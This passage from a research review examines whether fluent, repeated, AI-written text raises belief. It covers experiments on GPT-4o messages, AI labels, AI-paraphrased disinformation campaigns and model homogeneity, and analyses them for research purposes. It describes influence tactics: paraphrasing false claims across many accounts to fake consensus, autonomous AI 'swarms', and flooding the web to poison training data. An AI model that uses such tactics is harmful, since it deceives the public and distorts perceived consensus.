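In the second experiment, 100 people imagined running a Twitter account about general knowledge. Their willingness to post averaged 2.43 out of six for repeated statements and 2.30 for new ones. Both experiments may understate the effect, because people had already seen the "new" statements once by the last set of ratings.

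Vellani and colleagues argue that repetition increases sharing by making statements seem more accurate. In their first experiment, repetition raised perceived accuracy by 3.7 points, and each extra point of perceived accuracy was associated with a 0.62-point increase in willingness to share. Multiplying the two gives 2.3 points, about the whole effect of repetition on sharing. But the experimenters controlled only repetition, so the association between accuracy and sharing could partly run the other way. About half the participants in this experiment rated their willingness to share first, and they may then have rated the statements they wanted to share as more accurate to be consistent.

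The study's title overstates its evidence, because no participant posted anything. On a real account, people also think about how a post will make them look and whether their friends will care. These motives may be especially strong in politics, where earlier studies of repetition and sharing had mixed results, as Vellani and colleagues note.

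## Is text written by language models easier to read, and is it believed for that reason?

Almost all the research described so far used text written by people. Readers often say that text from language models is easier to read than text by people, even when a readability formula scores it as harder, and they tend to rate it as truer. It is less clear that they believe it because it is easier to read, since the experiments that measured both ease and belief varied who wrote the text, which changes many other things besides ease.

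### Four experiments with GPT-4o

The most direct evidence comes from a preprint, *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better*. Its four experiments compared persuasive messages by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, with messages by people who were not expert writers. Readers judged how easy each message was to read, how true it seemed and how much they liked it.

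In the first two experiments, the human messages had better objective readability, but readers found the GPT-4o messages easier to read. They also rated the GPT-4o messages as truer and liked them more.

Harder wording is unlikely to explain the truth ratings, although readers could take long words and sentences as a sign of expertise. The third experiment matched the two sets of messages on objective readability, and GPT-4o's messages kept their advantage on all three ratings.

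In the fourth experiment, both sets of messages also made the same arguments, and readers still preferred the GPT-4o messages, so the choice of arguments can't fully explain the preference. It may still contribute, because a model trained on a vast amount of text may tend to produce the most typical arguments for a position. Readers have probably met these arguments before, so they would be easy to follow, and the illusory truth effect could make them seem truer.

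The preprint suggests that prediction is the explanation. On this view, readers constantly guess how a sentence will continue, and a language model writes by choosing likely continuations, so its text may match their guesses more often. That would raise conceptual fluency, as when "office" follows "post". The idea fits the results because two texts can make the same arguments and be equally readable by objective measures while one is much more predictable. To test it, researchers would need to vary predictability separately.

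Other studies have found that readers consider machine-written messages clear. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment by Lim and Schmälzle in which people rated AI messages about folic acid as clearer and better than human messages that Twitter users had often shared. The survey also cites a study in which model-written versions of people's arguments got higher ratings than the originals. Neither these studies nor the GPT-4o experiments compared AI text with the best human writing, and a skilled editor might well produce text that feels easier to read than GPT-4o's.

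### Does the ease cause the belief?

All four experiments measured ease, perceived truth and liking as outcomes of reading one kind of message or the other. None of them varied ease while keeping everything else the same. Messages with equal readability scores and the same arguments can still differ in order, tone, grammar and examples, any of which could affect belief directly.

Belief could also make text easier to read, because people find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false. Or readers with a good overall impression of a message may rate it highly on whatever the experimenter asks about.

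Statistics can't easily separate these possibilities. Suppose that each reader's ratings of ease and truth both equal her overall impression plus random noise, and that the noise varies as much as the impressions do. In this invented case, ease has no effect on belief. If GPT-4o's messages raise the impression by one point, both ratings rise by one point. Among readers of the same message, each extra point of ease goes with half a point more perceived truth, because half of the variation in ease comes from the shared impression. A standard mediation analysis would multiply the two numbers and attribute half of the rise in belief to ease:

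$$1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

A better experiment would leave the text unchanged and alter what readers think makes it easy to read. Some people would read GPT-4o's messages and others would read human messages with the same arguments, all in the same typeface. The experimenter would first tell half of each group that the typeface makes any text feel easy to read. Among those readers, GPT-4o's advantage in perceived truth should shrink if it depends on how easy the text feels to read, but stay about the same if it comes from clearer reasoning or a more expert tone. The experimenter would also measure attitudes before and after people read the messages.

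If GPT-4o's advantage were 0.4 standard deviations and the explanation halved it, such an experiment would need about 3,100 people, each rating one message, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. It would also need many messages from many writers, because a result based on only a few texts might reflect their quirks.

A second version could vary how easy GPT-4o's own text is to read, for instance by replacing predictable phrases with unusual ones that mean the same. This would be closer to real differences in writing, but independent judges would have to check that the claims were still equally strong. Combining the two methods would give much better evidence than either alone.

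A doctoral project at Utrecht University aims to fill part of this gap and plans to compare human-written and machine-written texts. According to its description, no research has examined how far processing fluency explains the effect of linguistic features on how convincing a text is.

There are reasons to expect that ease of reading has some causal effect on belief. *The Perceived Convincingness Model* (2023) proposes that people judge how convincing a message is partly by how easily they process it and how strong an emotion it produces. These feelings are crude but relevant evidence when the arguments themselves cause them. But the experiments on colour contrast and those in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* found small effects or no reliable ones. Felt ease is therefore unlikely to explain most of a large difference in belief between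 human-written and machine-written messages.

### Complex wording that feels easy

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) found that a model's arguments were harder to read than human arguments by objective measures, but just as persuasive. The paper reanalysed an experiment in which Anthropic measured people's agreement with 56 claims, on topics such as lab-grown meat and police body cameras, before and after they read an argument of about 250 words. The reanalysis used 672 responses to arguments by Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus, 522 responses to human arguments and 57 from a control group.

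Claude's arguments had a higher Flesch–Kincaid grade level and a more varied vocabulary than human-written ones. They also contained more moral language but were no more emotional. Carrasco-Farré concludes that the model's arguments take more effort to read and are equally persuasive, but by a different process. However, he calculated effort from features of the text and did not ask readers how hard they found it.

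The two sets of texts were equally persuasive, but complexity may still have made Claude's arguments less persuasive while something else, such as moral language, made up for it. Comparing the texts' average features can't show which features changed readers' minds.

His measure of vocabulary helps to explain how complex text could feel easy. It starts with entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words widely and low when it keeps using the same ones:

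$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^H$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the text that consists of word i. A text that used 100 different words equally often would score 100. Neither this measure nor the Flesch–Kincaid grade depends on word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence would make the text unreadable without changing either score.

Surprisal, by contrast, measures how unexpected a word is after the words that precede it:

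$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid \text{preceding words})$$

If "office" has a 90 per cent chance of coming next, its surprisal is about 0.15 bits, whereas "mortem", with a chance of one in a thousand, has a surprisal of about 10 bits. A text can therefore use long, rare and varied words where readers expect them, and it would score badly on objective readability but still be easy to follow.

Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, found this combination in the output of a much newer model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words, keeping the facts the same. It refused four because of their content, which left 496 pairs. On average, the rewrites used words 7.6 per cent less frequent in English, and their vocabulary was 32 per cent more diverse. Average surprisal was 6.5 per cent lower.

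The team estimated reading effort with another model, which they trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long readers would spend on each word.

| Average per article | Human original | GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 511.2 | 496.4 |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

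The predicted reading time per word was slightly longer for the rewrites, but they were shorter, so the predicted total fell by a second and a half out of nearly two minutes. Readers would hardly notice the difference. The rewrites that shortened their originals most tended to have the largest increases in predicted time per word, perhaps because they state the same facts in denser language.

These figures are predictions, as no one's eye movements were recorded while reading the rewrites. The model's average error on human text that it had not seen in training was 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the difference between originals and rewrites. Averaging over hundreds of articles can reveal a difference smaller than the typical error, but only if the model is equally accurate for both kinds of text. It was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, encyclopedia-style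 passages and an Agatha Christie novel, so it may be less accurate for GPT-5.6 Terra's style.

The surprisal figures are similarly limited because Cekini and colleagues calculated them with a small language model, and text written by one language model may be more predictable to another than to people. The results show that complex vocabulary and predictable wording can occur together. They only weakly support the idea that predictability makes machine-written text feel easier, because the predicted time per word rose even though surprisal fell.

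Whether a model's text is objectively easier to read than human text also depends on what the model is writing and who wrote the comparison text. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that model-written articles about COVID-19 were harder to read than human ones by readability formula. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked four models to paraphrase persuasive passages, with instructions only to keep the meaning and the level of persuasion. The average passage grew from 72 to 79 words and from 452 to 538 characters, or from about 6.3 to 6.8 characters per word.

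Models can also write simply when asked. In *Are AI or Humans More Trustworthy?*, Markowitz studied whether AI could simplify summaries of scientific papers for the public. GPT-4's versions were simpler than the human ones, and readers preferred them. But participants judged the authors' credibility, trustworthiness and intelligence, so their answers don't directly show whether they believed the science.

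### Facts, logic and a calm tone

Readers may also find machine-written text persuasive because it seems well argued. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people. According to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the team ran them in late 2022 with two early models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants stated their support for a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, before and after reading a short message. A control group read a neutral text on another topic.

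The models' messages changed attitudes about as much as messages by ordinary people. The models' messages had more influence on readers who thought the author used more facts, evidence and logical reasoning, and wrote in a dispassionate voice. Human messages had more influence on readers who saw the author as unique and original.

Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of message persuade in somewhat different ways. The experimenters could randomly assign the messages but not readers' impressions of the author. Someone persuaded to support a carbon tax may afterwards credit the author with good evidence, whatever the message contained. How easy a message feels to read could also affect these impressions, because an argument that is easy to follow may seem more logical. The study therefore offers a plausible alternative to ease as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out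 a role for ease.

*Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles*, a preregistered experiment with 1,746 Americans, similarly found that GPT-4's versions of human-written climate articles, with the same titles and content, were at least as persuasive as the originals. Appeals to hope, threat, sadness or anger made no detectable difference. Articles that readers rated as more convincing and more novel persuaded more, but these links are again correlations. The link with novelty fits poorly with the idea that people are persuaded mainly by familiar content, though an article can present new information in wording that is easy to read.

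### How preference training shapes style

Part of the style of current models comes from training on human preferences. From people's choices between pairs of answers, developers fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that should predict those choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from a formula based on people's preferences. The formula doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. A well-organised answer's score rises by the same amount whether people choose it because they can check its reasoning or because it looks thorough and they don't have time to check.

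A mild preference can strongly affect style. Suppose that people choose the longer, tidier and more confident of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will score that style about 0.4 points higher. A language model trained only to maximise the score would write that way every time, even though people chose the other answer 40 per cent of the time. In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, and they can correct for length, so the shift is usually less extreme.

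Preference training could favour answers that seem expert, including ones with harder words, as much as answers that are easy to read. The experiments can't show how much of GPT-4o's advantage comes from this training, because they compared the model with people and not with a version of it from before the training.

Length seems to affect belief. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. People also overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Their confidence matched accuracy more closely when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

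Longer explanations take more effort to read, so ease of reading probably doesn't explain this result. Readers may take length as a sign of knowledge or care, which would make it a peripheral cue in the elaboration likelihood model. Preference training that favours long answers could therefore make text seem truer without making it easier to process.

The evidence on confident wording is mixed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to persuade others in a chat-based quiz. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Participants chose the answer Claude supported 67.5 per cent of the time, and the answer the human persuaders supported 59.9 per cent of the time.

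Claude used extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" more often. In an analysis that included several features of the text, these words accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of its advantage, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.7. The estimate for length was 4.8 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so the contribution of length is very uncertain.

Liu and colleagues did not vary these features separately, and the extreme words may only reflect other differences in style. DeepSeek v3, which they tested later, used even more extreme words but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall. Models also don't always sound more certain than people. The model-written COVID-19 articles expressed slightly less certainty than the human ones.

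### Does knowing that a text is AI-written weaken it?

Labeling a text with its supposed author can leave its persuasive effect unchanged, even when readers believe the label. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which Gallegos and colleagues randomly assigned 1,601 Americans to read a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. A language model had written all the messages, but some were labeled as written by an expert AI model, some as written by a human policy expert, and some had no label.

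Support for the position in the message rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to this rise. It also did not change how accurate the message seemed or how willing people were to share it, even though 92 per cent of participants said they believed the label. Older people were more likely to react badly to the AI label than to the human one.

The result is good evidence against a large effect of labels in this setting, but a small one remains possible. If the standard deviation of people's shifts were 20 points, groups of about 530 would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 points, a third of the average shift. Every group read a message, so some of the average shift may come from people rating the same policy twice. The topics were not very divisive, the messages were deliberately factual, and calling the model an "expert" may have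 offset some distrust. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI can change.

*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) showed 1,641 people news, health posts, travel descriptions or jokes written by humans, and labelled each item as the work of a person, a person with AI help or an AI. The label didn't change how trustworthy, original or well presented people found the content, but it lowered their satisfaction and made them see the creator as less qualified and as having made less effort.

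Labelling messages as AI-written has had more effect in some studies of health messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated unlabelled AI anti-vaping messages higher than human tweets, but labels slightly lowered the AI ratings and narrowed the gap. In a study of vaccine messages, people preferred the AI versions until they learned the source, and then rated them below the human ones. These were mostly ratings of how good or effective a message seemed, and people may rate a message lower for being machine-written but still be persuaded by it.

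In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones less credible and misleading ones more credible. The 433 participants, all in China, rated eight posts about food safety and health, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Four posts were accurate and four misleading, and some carried a red warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The size of both effects depended on participants' attitudes towards AI.

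If the label had made people distrust everything from an AI, both kinds of post should have lost credibility, whereas if it had made them check the content more carefully, only the misleading posts should have. Alternatively, the label may have made readers less sure of their own judgment. In a pretest, the accurate posts Lin and Zhang chose had scored above 3.5 on a five-point scale, and the misleading ones between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would move both ratings towards the middle, which would produce the same crossover. The study used only eight posts, so particular topics or wordings may also have influenced the result.

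Labelling text as AI-written may even make some people more willing to listen. Tormala, a researcher at Stanford, told Stanford Report (2025) that people in his studies were more open to arguments against their own views when an AI presented the arguments. They thought that AI had no intention to persuade, was not inherently biased and had access to a lot of information. This openness is only a first step towards accepting an argument, but it could offset the distrust that other readers feel.

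None of these label experiments directly tests whether ease of reading affects belief, because the labels identify the author without giving readers a reason to discount how easy the text feels. A more informative label might say that language models write smooth prose whether or not their claims are true. If ease contributes to belief, this label should reduce belief in an easy-to-read message more than a plain "AI-generated" label does, and should have less effect on a message that readers find difficult.

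## Does repetition produced by language models raise belief?

In the most direct experiment so far, reading many AI-paraphrased versions of a false claim did not significantly raise people's belief in it, but it slightly raised their estimate of how many people accepted it. The experiment tested only one of four ways language models can repeat a claim to people.

| Where the repetition occurs | Example | Evidence from people |
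|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | A claim opens an answer and returns in its summary | None found in a brief search |
| Across turns of a chat | A chatbot restates a claim after the user objects | None found in a brief search |
| Across many accounts | Hundreds of accounts post one claim in different words | One randomised experiment with 1,200 people |
| Across users and models | People ask different models and get similar answers | Measurements of the answers, but no test of belief found |

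### Repetition within a chat

A brief search found no experiment that randomly varied how often a chatbot repeats a claim to a person. The closest match, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), tests language models as readers.

Based on research on human-written text, repetition within a model's answer could raise belief, as it does for trivia statements. But an answer that keeps returning to its conclusion may be more like Cacioppo and Petty's recorded argument, where agreement first rose and then fell as it was repeated. Readers may also skip a summary because they know what it will contain.

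Chats are harder to study because users influence how often the chatbot repeats itself. A chatbot often restates a claim because the user has doubted it. If researchers simply compared chats with more and less repetition, the claims repeated most would tend to be ones users already disbelieved. The chatbot may also add new reasons each time, which could persuade users even if the repetition had no effect.

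An experimenter could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which claims the chatbot restates while keeping the evidence and the number of turns the same. If each person judged only one claim and repetition raised belief by 0.17 standard deviations, the average effect for news headlines, the experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would need far fewer people if each judged several claims, some of them restated.

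### One claim in many wordings

Political campaigns often post the same text from many accounts. Readers who notice identical posts can guess that they come from a single source. A campaign can easily use a language model to give every account its own wording, so the posts may look like the views of many separate people.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, compared verbatim repetition across accounts, which they call "CopyPasta", with AI-paraphrased repetition, which they call "AIPasta". They took posts from two real Twitter campaigns in 2020. #StopTheSteal claimed that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the US presidential election, and #Plandemic claimed that a powerful group was using the coronavirus and a possible vaccine to gain money and power. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to reword posts that the campaigns had copied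 many times. The vocabulary of the new versions was 44 per cent more varied, while a computed score for similarity of meaning fell by only about 7 per cent.

In mid-2024, the team randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to three conditions. Each person read a page of posts about one campaign and answered questions about it, then did the same for the other campaign. In the verbatim condition (405 people), seven of the ten posts on each page repeated the campaign's claim in the same words. In the AI-paraphrased condition (401 people), seven of the ten expressed it in different words. The other 394 people read control posts.

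Participants then rated the truth of three statements on a six-point scale: the exact claim from the posts, the campaign's broad claim, and a related claim. They also estimated how many people accepted the broad claim (perceived consensus) and rated how likely they were to share one of the posts. The table shows the differences between conditions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Perceived consensus has a wider scale than the other outcomes.

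| Outcome | AI-paraphrased minus control | Verbatim minus control | AI-paraphrased minus verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in exact claim | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Belief in broad claim | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Belief in related claim | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | −0.08 (−0.21 to 0.05) |
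| Perceived consensus | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in any of the three statements. For AI paraphrases, the result closest to significance was a 0.133-point rise in belief in the exact claim (interval −0.021 to 0.287).

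AI paraphrases raised perceived consensus compared with the control posts, while verbatim repetition did not do so significantly. The two estimates are close and did not differ significantly (P = 0.487), so this doesn't show that paraphrasing works better. The increase from paraphrasing was small, about 0.16 standard deviations of people's average estimates, judging from its confidence interval.

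Other work suggests that AI wording isn't needed for this effect. Dash and colleagues cite an experiment by Pillai and Fazio in which perceived consensus rose by a similar amount whether one source repeated the same words or several sources used different words. The preprint *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that seeing false content raised people's estimates of how much others believed it by as much as it raised their own belief.

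Verbatim repetition made people less willing to share a post, while AI paraphrases made no detectable difference. A campaign that paraphrases may therefore avoid this drop in sharing. This is uncertain, because the difference between the two kinds of repetition was again not statistically significant (P = 0.075).

### The result among Republicans

In a comparison the team had not planned in advance, AI paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.304 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (interval 0.005 to 0.603, P = 0.046). The team tested whether political party and familiarity with the claims changed the results for each outcome, and reported only the significant differences. Two factors and six outcomes make at least twelve tests. With twelve independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 46 per cent.

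But explanations other than chance are also reasonable. AI paraphrases also raised perceived consensus more among Republicans than among Democrats (P = 0.026), and both campaigns already appealed more to Republicans. A new experiment that specified this comparison in advance could settle the question.

Some accounts of the study made stronger claims. ScienceBlog's *AI Makes Lies Look Like the Truth* reported that AI paraphrases can make false claims "appear more credible", although later in the article it said that belief increased only among Republicans. It also reported that participants judged the messages to come from independent sources, which is not among the paper's published results.

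An abstract for a talk on the same experiment, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, reported that AI paraphrases made people more willing to share the posts than the control condition. In the published paper, the estimated effect is slightly negative. A change in the analysis may explain the difference. Half the control group rated an original post and half rated a paraphrased one, and the published analysis compares each kind of repetition only with control participants who rated the same kind of post. This wasn't the preregistered analysis, but it is fairer because a paraphrased post might be more or less appealing than the original even to someone who has never seen the claim.

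### What size of effect does the experiment rule out?

A nonsignificant result can still be compatible with a useful effect, so the confidence interval matters more than the P value. Comparing the interval with the average illusory truth effect of g = 0.37 requires a standard deviation to convert g into points on the six-point scale.

Dash and colleagues give the average belief in the exact claim as 2.48, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 on either side. The half-width of such an interval is about 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of observations, so

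$$SD \approx \frac{0.07\sqrt{n}}{1.96}$$

This gives 1.24 points if the interval is based on 1,200 observations, one per person, and 1.75 if it is based on 2,400, one per rating. The interval around the difference between the two repetition groups implies about 0.93 for the average of each person's two ratings. A lower figure is expected here because averages vary less than single ratings.

| Standard deviation | g = 0.37 in points | g = 0.17 in points |
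|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The interval for AI paraphrases ends at 0.287 points, so it excludes the average illusory truth effect whichever of the three standard deviations is right. It doesn't clearly exclude the smaller average for news headlines, which lies inside the interval under two of the standard deviations and just outside it under the third. AI paraphrases could therefore raise belief about as much as repeating a headline does. The interval for verbatim repetition ends at 0.164 points, so it is less compatible with an effect of that size.

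The average of 0.37 is, if anything, too low a benchmark for this experiment, because it comes from studies that showed each statement once before the test. These participants saw the claim seven times, which would normally raise belief further.

### Why belief hardly changed

Dash and colleagues suggest that the claims were too implausible for repetition to have much effect. Average belief was between 2.48 and 2.86 on the six-point scale, below the midpoint of 3.5. In Bowes and Fazio's experiment, one exposure raised belief in conspiracy statements that started at a similar level by only 0.08 points, so a rise of 0.133 isn't surprisingly small. The political difference also fits this explanation. Republicans in the control condition rated the exact claims at 3.93 and Democrats at 2.01, and repetition seems to influence undecided people most. But Republicans may also have been more receptive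 because they wanted the claims to be true.

Participants had probably met the claims before, too. Both campaigns were prominent in 2020, and the experiment took place nearly four years later. On Hassan and Barber's logarithmic curve, where each doubling adds about 0.24 points, seven exposures to a new claim would raise its rating by about 0.72 points. For someone who had already met it 20 times, seven more would add only 0.10:

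$$0.24 \times \log_2\frac{1+27}{1+20} \approx 0.10$$

The curve is based on obscure trivia, so its numbers are only illustrative. In the experiment, AI paraphrases raised perceived consensus more among people less familiar with the claims, but the results section includes no such finding for belief.

The team also suggests that the result may have been weak because people rated claims from one campaign at a time instead of judging repeated and new claims side by side. Researchers could easily test this by asking people about several claims from the same campaign, only some of which had appeared in the posts. If the lack of contrast is the reason, the weak result would apply mainly to feeds that one message dominates.

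The experiment also took place in a single session, with a median length under nine minutes. Showing all the repetitions on one page may be the problem, because Dash and colleagues cite evidence that repeated exposures raise belief more when they are spread over time. The short delay before the test is unlikely to be the problem, because Ye and colleagues found an effect at least as large in immediate tests as in later ones.

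Because seven of the ten posts were similar, the campaign may also have been obvious to participants, and suspicion may have lowered belief, as it did in the microcredit interview. Participants rated the posts' intent to persuade at 5.14 out of six in the verbatim condition and 5.20 in the AI-paraphrased one. The team had expected paraphrases to look less like an attempt to persuade, but they didn't. This weakens the main reason to think that AI paraphrasing gives a campaign an advantage, at least when the posts appear together.

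Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound, because a real campaign could reach people for months. That may be right for people who see a campaign often. But participants in the experiment were told to take their time reading the posts, whereas people on social media can scroll past them, read replies that disagree or never see them. The effect of a real campaign on its average target could therefore be smaller than the effect in the experiment.

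### A propaganda site that switched to AI

A campaign must produce enough text to repeat its claims widely. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied the output of DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University had identified it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and it took most of its articles from other outlets. These articles made the site look genuine, which helped it spread invented stories, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

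Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word. It then began rewriting them with a language model. The researchers could tell partly because some articles included the model's notes about its instructions. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site published 2.4 times as many a day after the switch as it had during an earlier, more active period. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

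The team also tested 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, on 880 American adults. An article from either period made readers agree more with its main point. The later articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods (P = 0.513).

Wack and colleagues can't rule out that other things changed inside the operation at the same time. The site also began to draw on different sources, including Fox News, so the survey compares two ways of running a propaganda site rather than human and AI versions of the same articles. The study covers a single case, and Wack told PsyPost that the results do not apply to campaigns in other contexts (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*).

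The study shows that AI use can accompany a large increase in propaganda without an obvious loss of quality. It doesn't test repetition, because the survey didn't vary how often people saw a claim. The additional articles also covered a wider range of topics, so the site did not simply publish the same claims more often.

More text doesn't guarantee more exposure. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, using people rather than language models. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A campaign that produces ten times as many posts may mostly reach the same small audience ten times as often, and each further repetition raises belief by less.

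### Forecasts of false consensus

The 2016 figures come from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026), which argues that AI could overcome the limits of such operations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. These accounts could spread a claim through many separate communities and like one another's posts, making it look as if many independent people agreed.

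Schroeder and colleagues are forecasting these harms, which they describe as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms, governments and the public respond. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* notes that they give no timeline. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

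Less autonomous campaigns may already be common. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) searched posts about the 2024 US presidential election for groups of similar AI-generated messages and found increasing signs of both AI-generated content and coordination. The study relied on automated classifiers, which make mistakes, and did not measure whether anyone believed the posts.

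The warning about false consensus assumes that AI accounts can make a view seem more popular and that people will adopt the view because it seems popular. The experiment on AI paraphrases modestly supports the first assumption. Perceived consensus rose slightly, but participants' belief in the broad claim did not detectably increase. Swarms might still be more effective than ten posts on a page because they could, for instance, build trust over months or tailor messages to each community, neither of which the experiment tested.

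Schroeder and colleagues also describe how a campaign could reach people who never see its posts. Operators could flood the web with copies of a claim so that developers' software collects them as training data. Later models could repeat the claim to their users. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" has published the same articles on hundreds of domains with few human visitors, which suggests it may be aimed at software. If several developers collected the same material, people could hear the same false claim from several models.

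### Similar answers from different models

Models may give similar answers even when no one is running a campaign, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. It found that a single model often repeats itself and that different models give very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

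Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute both the description and the measurement. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found one dominant idea, a river, in 80.5 per cent of the answers, followed by many rare ones. In responses that the original team shared with them, the river figure was 90.2 per cent, and weaving made up only 3.3 per cent. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

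Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the measurement applies more widely, because researchers often compare texts with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, so nearly any two answers on one topic would look alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs passed the paper's threshold for high similarity. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity between models remains after a fairer comparison.

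The original study also didn't compare models with people, who may all think of rivers too. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did, using standard creativity tests. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models' answers in that study were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the answers' structure.

For repetition, it matters whether models share ideas or wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured both in 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended questions. They calculated the average distance D between answers from one model, between answers from different models, and between randomly chosen answers to any of the questions, and combined them into a score:

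$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different models}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same model}}}$$

A score of 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs. The score was 0.91 for overall meaning, measured by embeddings, and 0.81 when the researchers matched individual sentences by meaning. It was only 0.51 and 0.34 on two measures of shared wording. Someone who asks several models the same question will therefore tend to get gist rather than verbatim repetition.

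Qiu and colleagues also compared models released from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed significantly, answers from the same model became more alike, while answers from different models became less alike. If this continues, people who use the same model will get increasingly similar answers, but people who consult several models may get somewhat more variety.

None of these studies tested whether people believed the answers. They also used open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time, and a metaphor is neither true nor false. Models could produce similar metaphors and still make different factual mistakes, or the reverse.

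If models do share factual errors, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Take the earlier example of a question with eleven possible dates, where each source is right 60 per cent of the time. If two independent sources give the same date, the chance that it is right rises to 96 per cent. Now suppose the sources are two language models, and that half the time the second gives the same answer as the first because both learned it from the same text. The chance becomes

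$$\frac{0.6\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6)}{0.6\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6) + 0.4\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.04)} \approx 0.70$$

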